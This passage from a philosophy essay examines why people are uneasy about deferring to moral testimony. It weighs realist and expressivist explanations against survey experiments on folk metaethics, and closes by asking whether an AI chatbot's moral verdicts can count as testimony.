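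The first reason is the strongest. *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (Brick 2024) describes some experimental evidence against the second. James Andow found that people were less likely to count a moral belief as knowledge if it came from testimony than if it came from first-hand experience. He found no such difference for descriptive beliefs, so part of the unease may be epistemic. But Andow also found signs that people perceive more disagreement and deception about moral matters than about descriptive ones, and a realist would expect this to make them wary of moral testimony.

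Blanchard's pair of cases is also flawed, because whether men and women have equal moral status is too easy a question, like Dave's about torturing babies. It would be strange, too, for an Orthodox Jew to have to ask whether pork is kosher. A fairer comparison would use a hard moral question.

Hyun's version of the argument, which starts only from how moral deference seems, doesn't equivocate. Blanchard's point still helps the realist against it, but the realist has to add that people accept a moral norm against deferring. The norm needn't be correct. Sreenivasen (2023) denies that any "stain" attaches to accepting advice from someone who knows the right thing to do when you don't. If he is right, people who accept a norm against taking such advice are mistaken, but their accepting it would still explain their unease.

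### Thinking for yourself as a contribution to society

Hyun proposes two norms of this kind. He argues that most adults work through moral questions themselves, often in conversation with others, and that everyone benefits. People hear the arguments against their views, which they must do to hold those views with justification. They can learn to reason about morality by watching others do it well. They are also less likely to be wronged, because their neighbours understand morality better. Hyun includes the pleasures of moral debate and of novels such as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* among the benefits. Someone who defers misses a chance to contribute to them, and on Hyun's *social goods* account, people are sometimes uneasy about deference because they dimly recognise this.

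Hyun develops a suggestion from Hazlett's *Towards Social Accounts of Testimonial Asymmetries*. In *The Social Value of Non-Deferential Belief*, Hazlett discusses the charge that preferring beliefs you have formed yourself is selfish or egotistical. On a social account, the charge applies instead to the person who defers, because they take from the common stock of beliefs without adding to it.

One person's deference hardly affects a stock this large, so Hyun's second account appeals to fairness. Suppose you are in a leaking lifeboat and the other passengers are bailing fast enough to keep it afloat. Your help isn't needed, but it would be unfair to sit and watch. According to Hyun's *fair play* principle, you have a strong but defeasible duty to do your share if three conditions hold: the others can't easily exclude you from the benefit, you couldn't get it without them, and you would consider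 it worth your share of the burden. The second condition handles a counterexample from the philosopher A. John Simmons. During a drought, your neighbours dig a trench to bring river water to the whole street, while you dig a deeper well of your own. You don't owe them any digging, because your well gives you water without their trench.

Both accounts allow for the cases of deference that bother nobody. A four-year-old can't contribute much yet, and the drunk man can go back to thinking for himself in the morning. But the fair play principle forbids free riding, which a single act of deference needn't be. A passenger who has bailed water for most of the night may rest, and someone who has thought hard about a hundred moral questions has arguably done her share. Yet it still sounds odd when she takes Ruth's word about boxing. A recluse who works out all her moral views alone and never mentions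 them contributes almost nothing, but her views don't seem suspect in the same way.

Hyun also objected to antirealist explanations, arguing that people aren't put off by flaws they haven't noticed. By the same reasoning, he should worry that few people who hear "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" are thinking, even vaguely, about public goods.

Fileva's account avoids this problem by treating the norm as part of a practice that people can follow without knowing its purpose. In the modern West, she argues, adults expect one another to take part in *collective moral governance*, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. Everybody's moral judgment counts, including a gut feeling that some conclusion can't be right. People discourage each other from citing someone else's authority for their moral views, so that everyone keeps exercising their own judgment. This creates a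 presumption against deference, which good reasons can override, for example when the stakes are high. There is no such presumption in physics because people think the best way to discover its truths is to leave the work to specialists.

Fileva gives an example of deference that is epistemically sound but improper. You are one of two reviewers of a manuscript, and the other is better qualified. Copying her verdict would probably make yours more accurate, but then you wouldn't be doing your job.

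A group might want such a rule because deference can make its majority less reliable. Suppose five people vote on moral questions, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. Ruth, who has no vote, is right 80% of the time. Each voter would become more reliable by copying her, but if all five did, the majority would be right only 80% of the time.

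The same arithmetic holds for five doctors voting on a diagnosis, so it doesn't explain why the norm should be specifically moral. It also suggests that an outsider should adopt the majority's verdict, which is more reliable than Ruth's. But "Boxing is wrong. The committee voted four to one" sounds hardly better than citing Ruth. Fileva answers the first problem by saying that moral life is complex, and no one person or group can take proper account of all the perspectives that matter. This is plausible for questions about war or immigration, but less so for whether to tell your friend about her husband's affair.

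Fileva's norm also forbids more than deference. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, the soldiers Williams and Bates obey the king but decline to judge whether his war is just. They don't adopt his moral view, but by Fileva's standard they still fail to do their part. Yet their attitude doesn't seem odd in the way that believing the war just on the king's word would. The norm also barely applies to the friend's cousin who "did something immoral", since nobody needs your verdict on him and you have nothing to reason about.

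### Autonomy and authenticity

Other proposed norms concern the person who defers rather than her community. Crisp (2014), in *Moral testimony pessimism*, thinks that relying on moral testimony is bad to some degree even when it is best overall, partly because autonomy is valuable. Lee, Robson and Sinclair explain in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence* that, on Crisp's view, a person who accepts moral testimony gives someone else control over her moral sensibility. Even if she does this freely, she isn't governing herself on that occasion, so her life is a little less autonomous.

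Fileva objects that if deferring gives up control, it does so on any subject, so an appeal to autonomy doesn't explain why moral deference seems more troubling than other kinds. She adds that people who defer keep "indirect autonomy" because they choose whom to trust. A parent who takes her child to a holistic healer instead of a doctor, for example, is still responsible for the outcome. Crisp could reply that governing yourself matters more in morality than in meteorology, but he would have to explain why.

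Lee and colleagues show that a norm of this kind can forbid forming a moral judgment on someone's word without forbidding you to become less sure of a judgment you already hold when others disagree. If you calculate your share of a restaurant bill as £17.88, and nine equally competent friends all get £17.99, you should suspect that you have made a mistake. Similarly, a friend's disagreement about the death penalty can give you grounds to doubt your own reasoning. Checking whether your judgment is reliable is part of governing yourself, so autonomy doesn't rule it out.

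This fits how people talk. It makes sense to say, "I'm less sure now that boxing is all right. Ruth thinks it's wrong." But Fletcher can explain this too, since you can become less sure without acquiring a new feeling.

Mogensen (2015), in *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity*, proposed that the unease comes from the ideal of authenticity, or being true to yourself. This proposal has some experimental support. Brick tested it on Americans recruited online, who read about Eleanor, a woman who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. In one version, Eleanor simply believes her friend and becomes a vegetarian. In the other, she thinks it through and reaches the same conclusion.

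In the first study, the 451 participants felt less positively about Eleanor when she deferred, and were less inclined to agree that she was "being true to herself". The second study, with about 900 participants, added two versions in which the friend advises that meat cooks best on a searing pan. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

| What Eleanor does | Feelings about her | "Being true to herself" |
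| --- | --- | --- |
| Defers about whether eating meat is wrong | 4.11 | 3.59 |
| Thinks about it herself | 4.81 | 5.09 |
| Defers about how to cook meat | 4.94 | 4.85 |
| Looks into it herself | 4.94 | 5.60 |

Deferring about cooking made Eleanor seem a little less authentic, but participants liked her just as much. When she deferred about morality, they liked her less, and their ratings of her authenticity statistically accounted for about 70% of that difference.

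These results show a real but mild asymmetry. When Eleanor deferred about eating meat, participants' average feeling about her was slightly negative in the first study and very slightly positive in the second. Brick also measured how authentic Eleanor seemed without varying it independently, so some participants may have denied that she was being true to herself *because* they disliked how she had made up her mind. And giving up meat changes a person's life much more than buying a new pan. A useful further study would test how people feel about Eleanor if she becomes a vegetarian because her friend says that meat is unhealthy.

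What the norm forbids depends on what people mean by authenticity, and Brick considers several possibilities. People may think that a person's moral outlook makes her who she is, so she should act on her own outlook. But a woman whose deepest commitment is to treating others well could be true to herself in asking her wiser sister what to do. Alternatively, people may suspect the deferrer of passing off another person's judgment as her own. But someone who says "Ruth told me" gives Ruth all the credit, so that can't be what is wrong with saying it. Mogensen himself doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives philosophical scrutiny. If it doesn't, the unease is poor evidence that moral deference is wrong.

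### An oddness that may be neither moral nor epistemic

All these norms would support Blanchard's reply to the argument against realism. But Blanchard considers only epistemic and moral inappropriateness, and Fletcher allows that the problem could be of some other kind. He points to the psychology of forming a moral judgment on someone's word. He thinks people very rarely do this, that their reports of it sound like jokes, and that listeners take the resulting judgment to be half-hearted. A mental state can be strange without violating any norm. And a theory of what moral judgments are, unlike a theory of which acts are wrong, should have implications for how people can form them. If moral judgments are ordinary beliefs, we would expect people to form them as easily as other beliefs when they trust the speaker.

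So Blanchard can't dismiss Fletcher's evidence by saying that realism is compatible with any moral norm. A realist has to show that a norm could produce the same evidence.

Jury trials suggest that it could. "He's guilty. The foreman told me" is unremarkable from a reporter outside the courtroom, but from a juror it sounds like a joke. Other jurors would doubt that he had made up his mind and would expect him to change his vote if pressed. We would also expect jurors to say such things rarely. Yet whether the defendant did it is a question of fact, and the juror could easily believe the foreman. The remark sounds wrong because a juror's job is to reach his own verdict. If Fileva is right that adults treat one another as something like jurors on moral questions, we should expect all three of Fletcher's observations.

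People can follow a norm without knowing its rationale, as children do when they learn not to interrupt. So Fletcher's doubt that people avoid moral deference out of concern for moral worth is no objection to this explanation.

The two explanations make different predictions about other societies. If the unease arises because feelings are hard to acquire on someone's word, moral deference should seem odd everywhere. If it arises from a local norm, deference should seem ordinary where people don't accept that norm. Fileva argues that some traditional and religious communities encourage moral deference, to elders or to figures such as Confucius. This favours the norm explanation, but not decisively, since Fletcher has shown that much religious deference isn't purely moral. A good test would be to ask people in such communities how they react when an elder gives a verdict, without reasons, on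 a question that their shared principles don't settle.

### Why a community would have such a norm

An expressivist could accept all of this. Fletcher notes that noncognitivists are as free as anyone to adopt a first-order explanation of the unease. But the expressivist could then ask why people accept a norm against deferring about right and wrong but no such norm about arctic foxes, and claim that expressivism explains the difference.

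Her answer would start from what moral talk is for. In *Practical Expressivism*, Sinclair treats morality as a device for coordination, which people use to build and refine mutually beneficial patterns of behaviour. Köhler (2022), reviewing the book, calls this thesis about function a core but underappreciated part of expressivism. According to *Practical Expressivism, Expression, and Quasi-Realism*, people who make a moral judgment show that they are prepared to defend their attitude and to insist that others accept it.

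Suppose you tell a boxing fan that watching boxing is wrong. You are asking him to give up something he enjoys, and he will want to know why. If all you can say is that Ruth told you, you can't defend the demand, and he has no reason to comply unless he trusts Ruth too. He also can't count on you to keep your view, since you may drop it if Ruth changes her mind. People who use moral talk to settle how they will live together therefore have good reason to discourage demands that the speaker can't defend. This reason doesn't apply when you pass on how far the foxes range, because you aren't demanding anything.

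This explains the asymmetry better than an appeal to autonomy does, and also explains why listeners find the deferrer's judgment half-hearted. But coordination could also be a reason *for* deference. Drivers coordinate by keeping to the side of the road the authorities chose, and a town that adopted all of Ruth's verdicts would have no moral disagreements left. The expressivist has to add that people want arrangements that suit everybody, and that Ruth can't be trusted to represent the boxing fans' interests. That seems right, but it is a point about interests and power that a realist can also make.

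Realists can also accept that morality has a coordinating function. Lee and colleagues suggest that one goal of moral inquiry is to get people to *act* rightly together, as well as to agree about what is right. They use this to explain why we might discount the views of Bertie, who reliably judges what is wrong and then does it anyway. When he says that eating meat is wrong while eating a steak, his opinion seems to count for less than that of Sally, who is equally reliable but lives by her views. They think some realists may miss this if they suppose that the goal is only to see moral matters correctly and pass the knowledge on. But Lee and colleagues describe the goal as bringing people's actions into line with the moral facts, which a realist could accept.

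Jones and Schroeter also say a moral community has two tasks: working out what is really valuable and coordinating what its members do. They think deliberating well together can require limited deference, so the need to coordinate won't always be a reason to think for yourself.

A practice can serve to coordinate people and still describe the world. Pilots coordinate by telling one another their altitude, and what they say is true or false depending on how high they are flying. So even if moral talk exists to coordinate people's commitments, moral judgments could still be beliefs about moral facts.

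Realists have their own explanation of why people would come to hold the norm. Everyone has to make moral decisions nearly every day, often with no time to consult anybody, so a society can't leave them to specialists as it leaves physics to physicists. People who are used to handing over their moral judgment are also easier to lead into atrocities. Fileva warns that a moral authority may turn out to be selfish, and that a society which expects deference risks becoming repressive. These are good reasons to teach children to think for themselves, whatever the nature of moral judgments.

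The expressivist may retain a small advantage. On Sinclair's theory, the link between calling something wrong and making a demand you are prepared to defend is part of what moral judgment is. A realist has to add the further fact that people use their moral beliefs to make demands on one another. But people obviously do this, so the norm is at most slightly more likely to exist if expressivism is true.

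If the unease comes from a moral norm that realists and expressivists can both accept, an antirealist can't infer from the norm alone that realism is false. But expressivism could still be part of the best explanation of why people have that norm. The duty to keep promises is similar. Hume thought it rests on a useful human convention, while Kant thought that reason itself requires people to keep their promises. Both accept the duty, so nobody can refute either of them just by pointing out that people disapprove of breaking promises, but one of them may still explain the duty better.

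## Whether people who resist moral testimony doubt that there are moral facts

An antirealist can explain the unease by what people believe about morality. If people suspect, perhaps only tacitly, that there are no moral facts, they will see little point in asking Ruth about boxing. The No-Truth Account was a *belief explanation* of this kind. Fletcher's *attitude explanation* is instead that feelings are hard to adopt on someone's word, whatever people think about moral facts.

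Only the belief explanation predicts that antirealists resist moral testimony more than realists do, and it predicts this only for some antirealists. A cultural relativist, who thinks that acts are wrong when most people in her culture think so, can learn what is wrong from a neighbour who knows what others think, much as Hyun could learn from a friend whether an email was rude. An individual subjectivist, who thinks that acts are wrong for her only if she thinks so, cannot learn what is wrong from the neighbour, and neither can an error theorist or an emotivist. A study that groups all antirealists together could therefore miss a real effect.

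### What people say about relying on a friend

*Why don't we trust moral testimony?* (Andow 2019) reports the first experiment on how ordinary people regard moral testimony. In October 2016, Andow recruited 301 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. He randomly assigned each person to questions about whether a painting is large, whether a painting is beautiful, or whether an action is immoral. Participants imagined learning the answer from a friend or from first-hand experience. They then rated how legitimate it would be to rely solely on that source, and whether they would know the answer if they relied on it. The table gives the average ratings, on scales from −100 to 100.

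| Judgment | Legitimate: first-hand | Legitimate: friend | Knowledge: first-hand | Knowledge: friend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The painting is large | 47 | −1 | 46 | 47 |
| The action is immoral | 31 | −32 | 37 | −22 |
| The painting is beautiful | 56 | −48 | 53 | −38 |

The asymmetry is clearest in the ratings for knowledge. On average, participants denied that a friend's word could give them moral knowledge. Their ratings for morality and for size differed by about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

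The gap in legitimacy was smaller, at 0.6 standard deviations. Relying on a friend instead of first-hand experience lowered legitimacy ratings by 63 points for morality and 48 points for size, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. So participants had some reservations about relying solely on a friend, even about size.

Andow's moral question resembles Fletcher's case of the cousin because participants didn't know what the action was. The friend might have known, so the deference wasn't clearly pure. It is also hard to say what it would mean for first-hand experience to "tell you" that an action is immoral.

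Brick's experiments with Eleanor avoided these problems, and participants' feelings about her moral deference and her deference about cooking differed by about 0.74 standard deviations. Brick didn't ask participants about metaethics, but did ask whether they thought eating meat was wrong. Those who thought so were more inclined to say Eleanor was being true to herself (the correlation was 0.38 in the second study). People's moral views can thus affect how they see someone who defers, and a study of their metaethical views would have to allow for this.

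### Whether doubts about moral facts explain the gap

Andow asked participants about metaethics. In his moral condition, they read that John says it's okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred says it isn't. They then rated how correct it was to say that one of the two was right, and how correct it was to say that there is no fact of the matter. In the other conditions, John and Fred disagreed about whether the Empire State Building is large or whether Van Gogh's sunflower paintings are beautiful. Andow also asked how often people disagree about such things, lie about them, or pretend to be good judges of them.

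He then used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of the statistical link between two things a third accounts for. Doubts about moral facts can explain why people trust a friend less about morality than about size only if people have more doubts about morality than about size, and people with more doubts trust testimony less.

Andow found some support for the second condition. People who gave more realist answers rated relying on a friend as slightly more legitimate (standardised coefficient 0.16). But the first condition failed, because participants were more inclined to see a fact of the matter about hitting people than about the size of the Empire State Building. If participants' metaphysical views affected the gap in legitimacy at all, those views made it smaller, and they had no detectable effect on the gap in knowledge.

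Perceived disagreement accounted for about 36% of the gap in legitimacy, and perceived deception for about 35%. These figures overlap, so one can't add them. Neither accounted for a detectable part of the gap in knowledge, which was the larger gap.

Participants did, however, doubt that there was a fact about whether the sunflower paintings are beautiful. These doubts accounted for about 35% of the gap in legitimacy between beauty and size, and 17% of the gap in knowledge, so the belief explanation may be partly right about beauty. This also shows that Andow's method could detect an effect of metaphysical views, which makes its failure to find one for morality more informative.

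The study was still a weak test of the belief explanation for morality. Hardly any moral question is easier than whether you may hit people just because you feel like it, while the question about the building used the vague word "large". If Andow had asked about abortion and the building's height in metres, participants would probably have been less realist about the moral question, and the results would have been more likely to support the belief explanation. Participants also answered the realism question about hitting people but the testimony questions about an unspecified action, and someone could easily be a realist about the first and have doubts about the second.

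### How far ordinary people are realists

Research on *folk metaethics*, the metaethical views of people who haven't studied philosophy, shows how much these views vary from issue to issue. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, describe an influential 2008 study by the psychologists Goodwin and Darley. Participants learned that someone disagreed with them about a moral statement. They could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither was mistaken, or that they might be mistaken themselves. They also separately judged whether the statement was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude".

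Goodwin and Darley concluded that many people regard their ethical beliefs as objectively true. But they scored almost 30% of answers to the disagreement question, and almost half of answers to the other question, as subjectivist. Most participants treated it as objectively true that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong, but not that stem cell research is permissible. When Wright and colleagues repeated the study and let participants decide which statements were moral, the share of objectivist answers ranged from 5% to 85% across statements.

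Goodwin and Darley counted "I might be mistaken and the other person correct" as a subjectivist answer. But this is what a modest realist would say, and it is the answer that gives someone the most reason to defer. If you think Ruth could be right about boxing and you could be wrong, you have a reason to listen to her.

In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried to measure ordinary people's metaethical views more carefully. They explained the difference between making a moral judgment and describing what morality is, tested whether participants had understood it, and included several kinds of antirealism among the possible answers. After excluding 55 of 172 people, mostly for answering carelessly or without understanding, they found that 77% of answers about morality in general were antirealist, as were 89% of answers about particular moral claims. Half the participants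 were consistently antirealist, and none was consistently realist.

These figures depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Suppose two people from the same culture disagree about the death penalty, and a participant says only one of them is right. Earlier researchers counted this as realism, but a cultural relativist would say the same, since only one of the two can agree with the culture's dominant view. Pölzler and Wright therefore also asked about people from different cultures. When they rescored their data the old way, the realist share rose from 13% to 35% for morality in general, and from 11% to 40% for particular claims.

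The stricter method can produce the opposite error. In *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions*, participants count as objectivists about helping the needy only if they say that one side is correct both when the two people share a culture and when they don't. Bush and Moss (2020) point out in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* that a universal rule can have different results in different places. If it is always wrong to insult people needlessly, then a gesture can be wrong in a country where it is an insult and harmless in another. A realist thinking this way might say that both people are right, and so not be counted as an objectivist.

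Classifying religious answers raises a similar problem. *Anti-Realist Pluralism* counts people as realists if they think that right and wrong depend on God's will. Pölzler and Wright's review counts them as antirealists, which raises the antirealist shares to 87% and 92%.

Noncognitivism was a minority view, and its popularity depended on how it was described. 30% of participants chose it when it was described as the theory that people who call something wrong are only expressing feelings or attitudes, but only 3% did when it was described by comparing morality to exclamations such as "Yeah!". The second task also offered other comparisons, which may have drawn some people away, but Ayer's theory evidently appeals to few people when put as bluntly as he put it.

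It isn't clear how many participants in these studies understand the questions. Goodwin and Darley invited participants to explain the disagreements, and excluded 7 of 102 explanations because the participants hadn't taken the disagreement at face value. Bush and Moss reread 100 of the explanations, and by their count only 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral views, while 44% attributed it to something else and 15% were unclear. One participant, asked about someone who saw nothing wrong with firing a gun into a crowded street, suggested that this person might be thinking of protecting others from a threat, which doesn't address whether morality is objective.

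People may also choose answers that make them look good. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) report in *Signaling (in)tolerance* that participants gave different metaethical answers when they tried to impress someone who agreed with them or someone who disagreed. But simply telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect, so it is unclear how much this affects ordinary surveys.

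Other recent studies have mixed results. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, argue that people are objectivists about harmful actions they see as unjust. *Are People Implicitly Moral Objectivists?* (2021) turned three of David Enoch's thought experiments into surveys and found that people are, on the whole, committed to objectivism even if they might deny it. But *Moral progress, knowledge and error* (2022) found that most people don't believe in objective moral knowledge, and that philosophers and philosophy students don't either.

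None of this shows how many people are expressivists of the modern kind. A quasi-realist will say that Fred is right about hitting people and John is wrong, so questions about disagreement can't distinguish her from a realist. Pölzler and Wright ran a pilot study to find out whether people think of moral truth as correspondence with facts, but many participants' explanations showed that they had seriously misunderstood the question.

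The belief explanation works only if people doubt that there is anything for Ruth to be right about. Even widespread doubts about *objective* truth may not be enough. *Moral progress, knowledge and error* found that people see moral knowledge as no more objective than knowledge of social conventions, or only slightly more so, yet people don't generally mind asking a friend about etiquette. The most common view of morality in general among Pölzler and Wright's participants was cultural relativism, with 36% of answers, and a cultural relativist has a reason to ask neighbours about right and wrong.

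### Religion and culture

If McGrath is right that the unease is common mainly in the relatively secular West, the belief explanation could account for this, since secular people may be more likely to doubt that there are moral facts. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, people with stronger religious beliefs did give more realist answers, with correlations of 0.34 for morality in general and 0.30 for particular claims. But this was almost entirely because they chose answers that mentioned God. Without those answers, the correlations fell to about 0.18.

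If religious people also turned out to be more comfortable with moral deference, that might be because they believe in moral facts, because much religious deference isn't purely moral, or because their communities approve of obedience.

Beebe, Qiaoan and colleagues found in *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2015) that Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants attributed objectivity to moral statements in very similar patterns. If unease about moral testimony were common in Poland but rare in China, differences in how objective people take morality to be probably wouldn't explain this, and a local norm like Fileva's would be a better candidate. But Brick's participants all lived in the United States and Andow didn't compare countries, so McGrath's suggestion remains a guess.

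### What would separate the two explanations

A better study would ask the same people, for many moral issues, whether a friend could be right when they were wrong and how they would feel about relying on the friend's word. If the belief explanation is correct, people should resist most on issues where they doubt there is anything to be right about, and individual subjectivists should resist more than cultural relativists. If convinced realists resist as much as everyone else, the belief explanation is probably wrong.

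Some familiar reactions count against the idea that people resist moral testimony because they doubt that there are moral facts. If Sousa and colleagues are right, people are firmly objectivist about cruel and unjust acts, so on this idea they should be less uneasy about deferring on whether such acts are wrong. Yet deferring about whether torturing babies is wrong seems worse than deferring about euthanasia. The question about torture is also much easier, which could explain the difference, so the study would have to compare questions of similar difficulty.

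If realists and antirealists resisted moral testimony equally, that wouldn't establish the attitude explanation, because a norm against deferring or ordinary distrust of moral advisers could produce the same result. To test the attitude explanation, researchers would need to ask people what they think they would feel after a trusted friend told them boxing is wrong. If people expect to disapprove of boxing right away but still find it odd to rely on her, then difficulty in acquiring the feeling isn't what bothers them.

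Correlations between metaethical views and resistance would be hard to interpret because misunderstood questions can hide a real connection. Suppose the correlation between realism and willingness to defer is 0.4 among people who understand the question about realism, and zero among everyone else. If 41% understand it, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the correlation in the whole sample will be about 0.4 × 0.41, or 0.16. That is as weak as the link Andow found, so his result is compatible with a moderate correlation among people who understood the question.

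Beliefs about moral facts can also correlate with deference without affecting it. According to Pölzler and Wright's review, people give more objectivist answers about a moral claim when experimenters lead them to think that more people accept it. Agreement also makes it seem safer to take a friend's word. So perceived agreement could make people both more realist and more willing to defer, without either causing the other. Disliking moral deference could also lead people to conclude that morality must be a matter of opinion.

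An experiment that changed people's metaethical views would avoid some of these problems. Researchers have tried reminding participants of God or of their own deaths, or making them feel disgusted. But it is unclear whether their results replicate, and disgust is a poor tool because it could affect moral feelings directly.

Even strong evidence for the belief explanation would give little support to antirealism. As Hyun's example of Alice and her car showed, a belief can explain someone's unease whether or not the belief is true. An antirealist could reply that popular opinion is evidence. Many realists say that morality seems objective to ordinary people and that this creates a presumption in favour of realism. Pölzler and Wright suggest that their findings might support the opposite presumption. But then the evidence for antirealism would come from surveys about moral facts, and the unease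 about deference would add nothing to it.

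## Accepting moral verdicts from an AI

Mina knows that her colleague Paul has been claiming expenses for client dinners that never happened. The sums are small, Paul has two children, and the company would probably dismiss him if it found out. Mina tells an AI chatbot everything she knows and asks whether she ought to report him. The AI answers "Yes, you ought to" and gives no reasons. Mina was undecided before, but now thinks she ought to report him.

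Most real conversations of this kind don't involve pure moral deference. The AI probably knows more than Mina about employment law, how companies treat people who report fraud, and how often small frauds grow into large ones, and its "yes" may reflect that knowledge. The case would be pure if none of this affected the answer and Mina knew that. She would then be in much the same position as someone who hears from Ruth that watching boxing is wrong, except that it is unclear whether the AI has any moral views.

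### Believing, acting and handing over the decision

Mina might believe the verdict. She might act on it without believing it, for example by reporting Paul because the audit closes tomorrow, though she is still unsure that this is right. Or she might hand over the decision by giving an AI agent access to her email and telling it to write to the finance department if it concludes that she ought to. She might then never learn what it concluded.

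Expressivism bears directly only on believing a moral verdict. If judging that she ought to report Paul consists in having an attitude, Mina may find it hard to form that attitude on the AI's word. But she doesn't need the attitude to send an email, or to let an agent send one. So if people's main worry about AI moral advice were that attitudes are hard to form on someone else's word, handing over the decision should bother them least.

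People seem more reluctant to let an AI act for them than to consult one. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people in the US and the UK how three AI advisers responded to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. The participants then imagined new tasks and chose which adviser, if any, they would use. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about which adviser could act on their behalf.

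The tasks were hypothetical, and people have ordinary reasons to be more careful about handing over control. An agent can send a message that its user can't take back, and the user may be blamed for it. These reasons also apply to booking a flight, so the result doesn't show that people are especially reluctant to delegate *moral* decisions. But it suggests that some of the reluctance to use AI advisers has little to do with what moral judgments are.

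### What the AI's "you ought to" expresses

For an expressivist, "You ought to report him" expresses an attitude, such as a plan or a feeling in favour of reporting. Whether an AI has such attitudes is disputed. If it has none, its sentence still means something, just as "Get well soon" does on a printed card, but the AI has no attitude for Mina to share.

Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compare an AI that could sort right from wrong without any motivation to a psychopath. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who makes a genuine moral judgment is at least somewhat motivated to act on it. Some psychopaths can tell what other people count as wrong but don't care, so internalists say they make moral judgments only in an "inverted comma" sense. On this view, the AI would also make moral judgments only in that sense.

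Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that emotivism and expressivism about attitudes or desires fit AI badly, because even a future AI capable of moral reasoning might have no emotions or desires. He thinks standard cognitivism has a parallel problem, since such an AI might not have beliefs in the human sense either. But his argument seems weaker against Allan Gibbard's later theory, on which moral judgments are plans. Lu's test for whether an AI has an ethics of its own requires it to form moral intentions, which he describes as plan-like commitments to future action. An AI that passed would therefore have something close to what Gibbard takes a moral judgment to be. Lu denies that present systems pass, but an AI agent working through a long task more plausibly has plans than emotions such as resentment.

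If the AI does have an attitude, Mina has the same difficulty acquiring it as she would a human adviser's. But her case is easier than the boxing case in one respect, because the verdict is about what to do, and it is easier to adopt someone else's plan than their feelings.

Adopting an AI's verdict is no harder if the AI has no attitudes. Mina could adopt the plan of reporting Paul after reading "Report him" in a fortune cookie, but she would have no reason to give the cookie any weight. A quasi-realist who explains trust in a moral adviser as endorsement of the adviser's way of forming attitudes can adapt that account to the AI. Mina may have found that the AI's verdicts on earlier cases were more perceptive than her own first reactions, and so endorse its way of producing verdicts. Expressivism therefore doesn't make it unintelligible to trust an AI that has no attitudes.

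### The verdict as a forecast of other people's judgments

Mina might also treat the answer as information about people. Frank and Klincewicz suggest that an AI simulating human moral judgment would work rather like a weather forecast, using a description of the case to predict the verdict people would reach. Current chatbots learn from vast amounts of human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, so "Yes, you ought to" may be good evidence that most competent people would approve of reporting Paul.

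On this reading, Mina's reliance on the AI is impure, because what people would approve of is an empirical fact, and the AI knows more about it than she does. But she still has to get from their approval to her own judgment. If she already thinks that she should do whatever fair-minded people would approve of, she draws the moral conclusion from her own premise, like the believer who relies on a priest to learn what God commands. If she has no such premise and just takes those people to be better judges than she is, this is pure moral deference again, but to them rather than to the AI, which only reports what they would approve of.

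A realist can make sense of all these readings too:

| If the AI's "yes" is | An expressivist can say | A realist can say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sentence with no attitude or belief behind it | Mina has no attitude to share, but she may endorse how the AI produces verdicts | It may still indicate a moral fact, as a thermometer indicates a temperature |
| The expression of an attitude or belief | Mina learns about the attitude but may not acquire it | Mina can acquire the belief, and perhaps knowledge |
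| A forecast of other people's judgments | Mina learns what others would approve of | It is evidence of a moral fact if those people judge well |

A later paper, *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (Klincewicz and Frank, 2018), compares an AI adviser built on realist assumptions to a moral microscope, which could reveal moral facts that people can't see unaided. But there is no agreed method for discovering moral facts. Chemists can test by experiment whether a molecule has the properties a theory predicts, but nobody can check a moral verdict about a liver transplant that way. If the designers get the method wrong, the AI may tell people to do something immoral, and they may do it.

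An adviser built on antirealist assumptions would be like an automated food critic, giving sophisticated opinions on matters of taste. Klincewicz and Frank conclude that if antirealism is true, users have no reason to prefer the AI's advice to their own moral intuitions, except where the AI supplies facts they lack.

That conclusion seems too strong. People have good reason to listen to food critics who notice things they miss or who share their tastes. A quasi-realist will also say that Mina's intuition about Paul may be mistaken, perhaps because she likes him, and that an adviser could help her correct it. The conclusion fits emotivism and individual subjectivism better than the views of Gibbard or Simon Blackburn.

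### Whether the AI's answer counts as testimony

Strictly speaking, deferring to someone on a moral question means adopting a moral judgment because they hold it. If the AI holds no moral judgments, Mina can't defer to it, however closely she follows its advice. One could then say that the debate about moral testimony doesn't apply to her.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella 2025) gives a reason to resist this. It uses the distinction between an *informant* and a *mere source* of information, which Miranda Fricker took from Edward Craig. A thermometer is a mere source. People may check its accuracy, but they don't argue with it or accept its apologies. They do argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed at evasive answers. Mina can reply that Paul has two children, and the AI may change its answer or stand by it. Petruzella concludes that people generally treat AI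 output as testimony, whatever it really is. His main concern is that people stop treating it as testimony when an AI describes its own inner states.

How people treat an AI doesn't settle whether its verdicts are testimony or instrument readings, since people also shout at machines that can't understand them. For a realist, the distinction matters little, because Mina can learn from the AI's verdicts either way if they are reliable. It matters more to someone who thinks that testimony requires a speaker who takes responsibility for what she says. If Ruth gives Mina terrible advice, Mina can hold it against her and Ruth may be ashamed. It isn't clear that an AI can take responsibility in this way, although the company that runs it might.

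"I ought to report him. The chatbot told me" sounds at least as odd as "Ruth told me". If so, the oddness doesn't depend on whether the adviser has an attitude of its own. This is consistent with Guy Fletcher's explanation, since he locates the difficulty in the hearer. It also suggests that people would remain uneasy even if philosophers agreed on whether AIs make moral judgments.

### How people rate moral advice from AI

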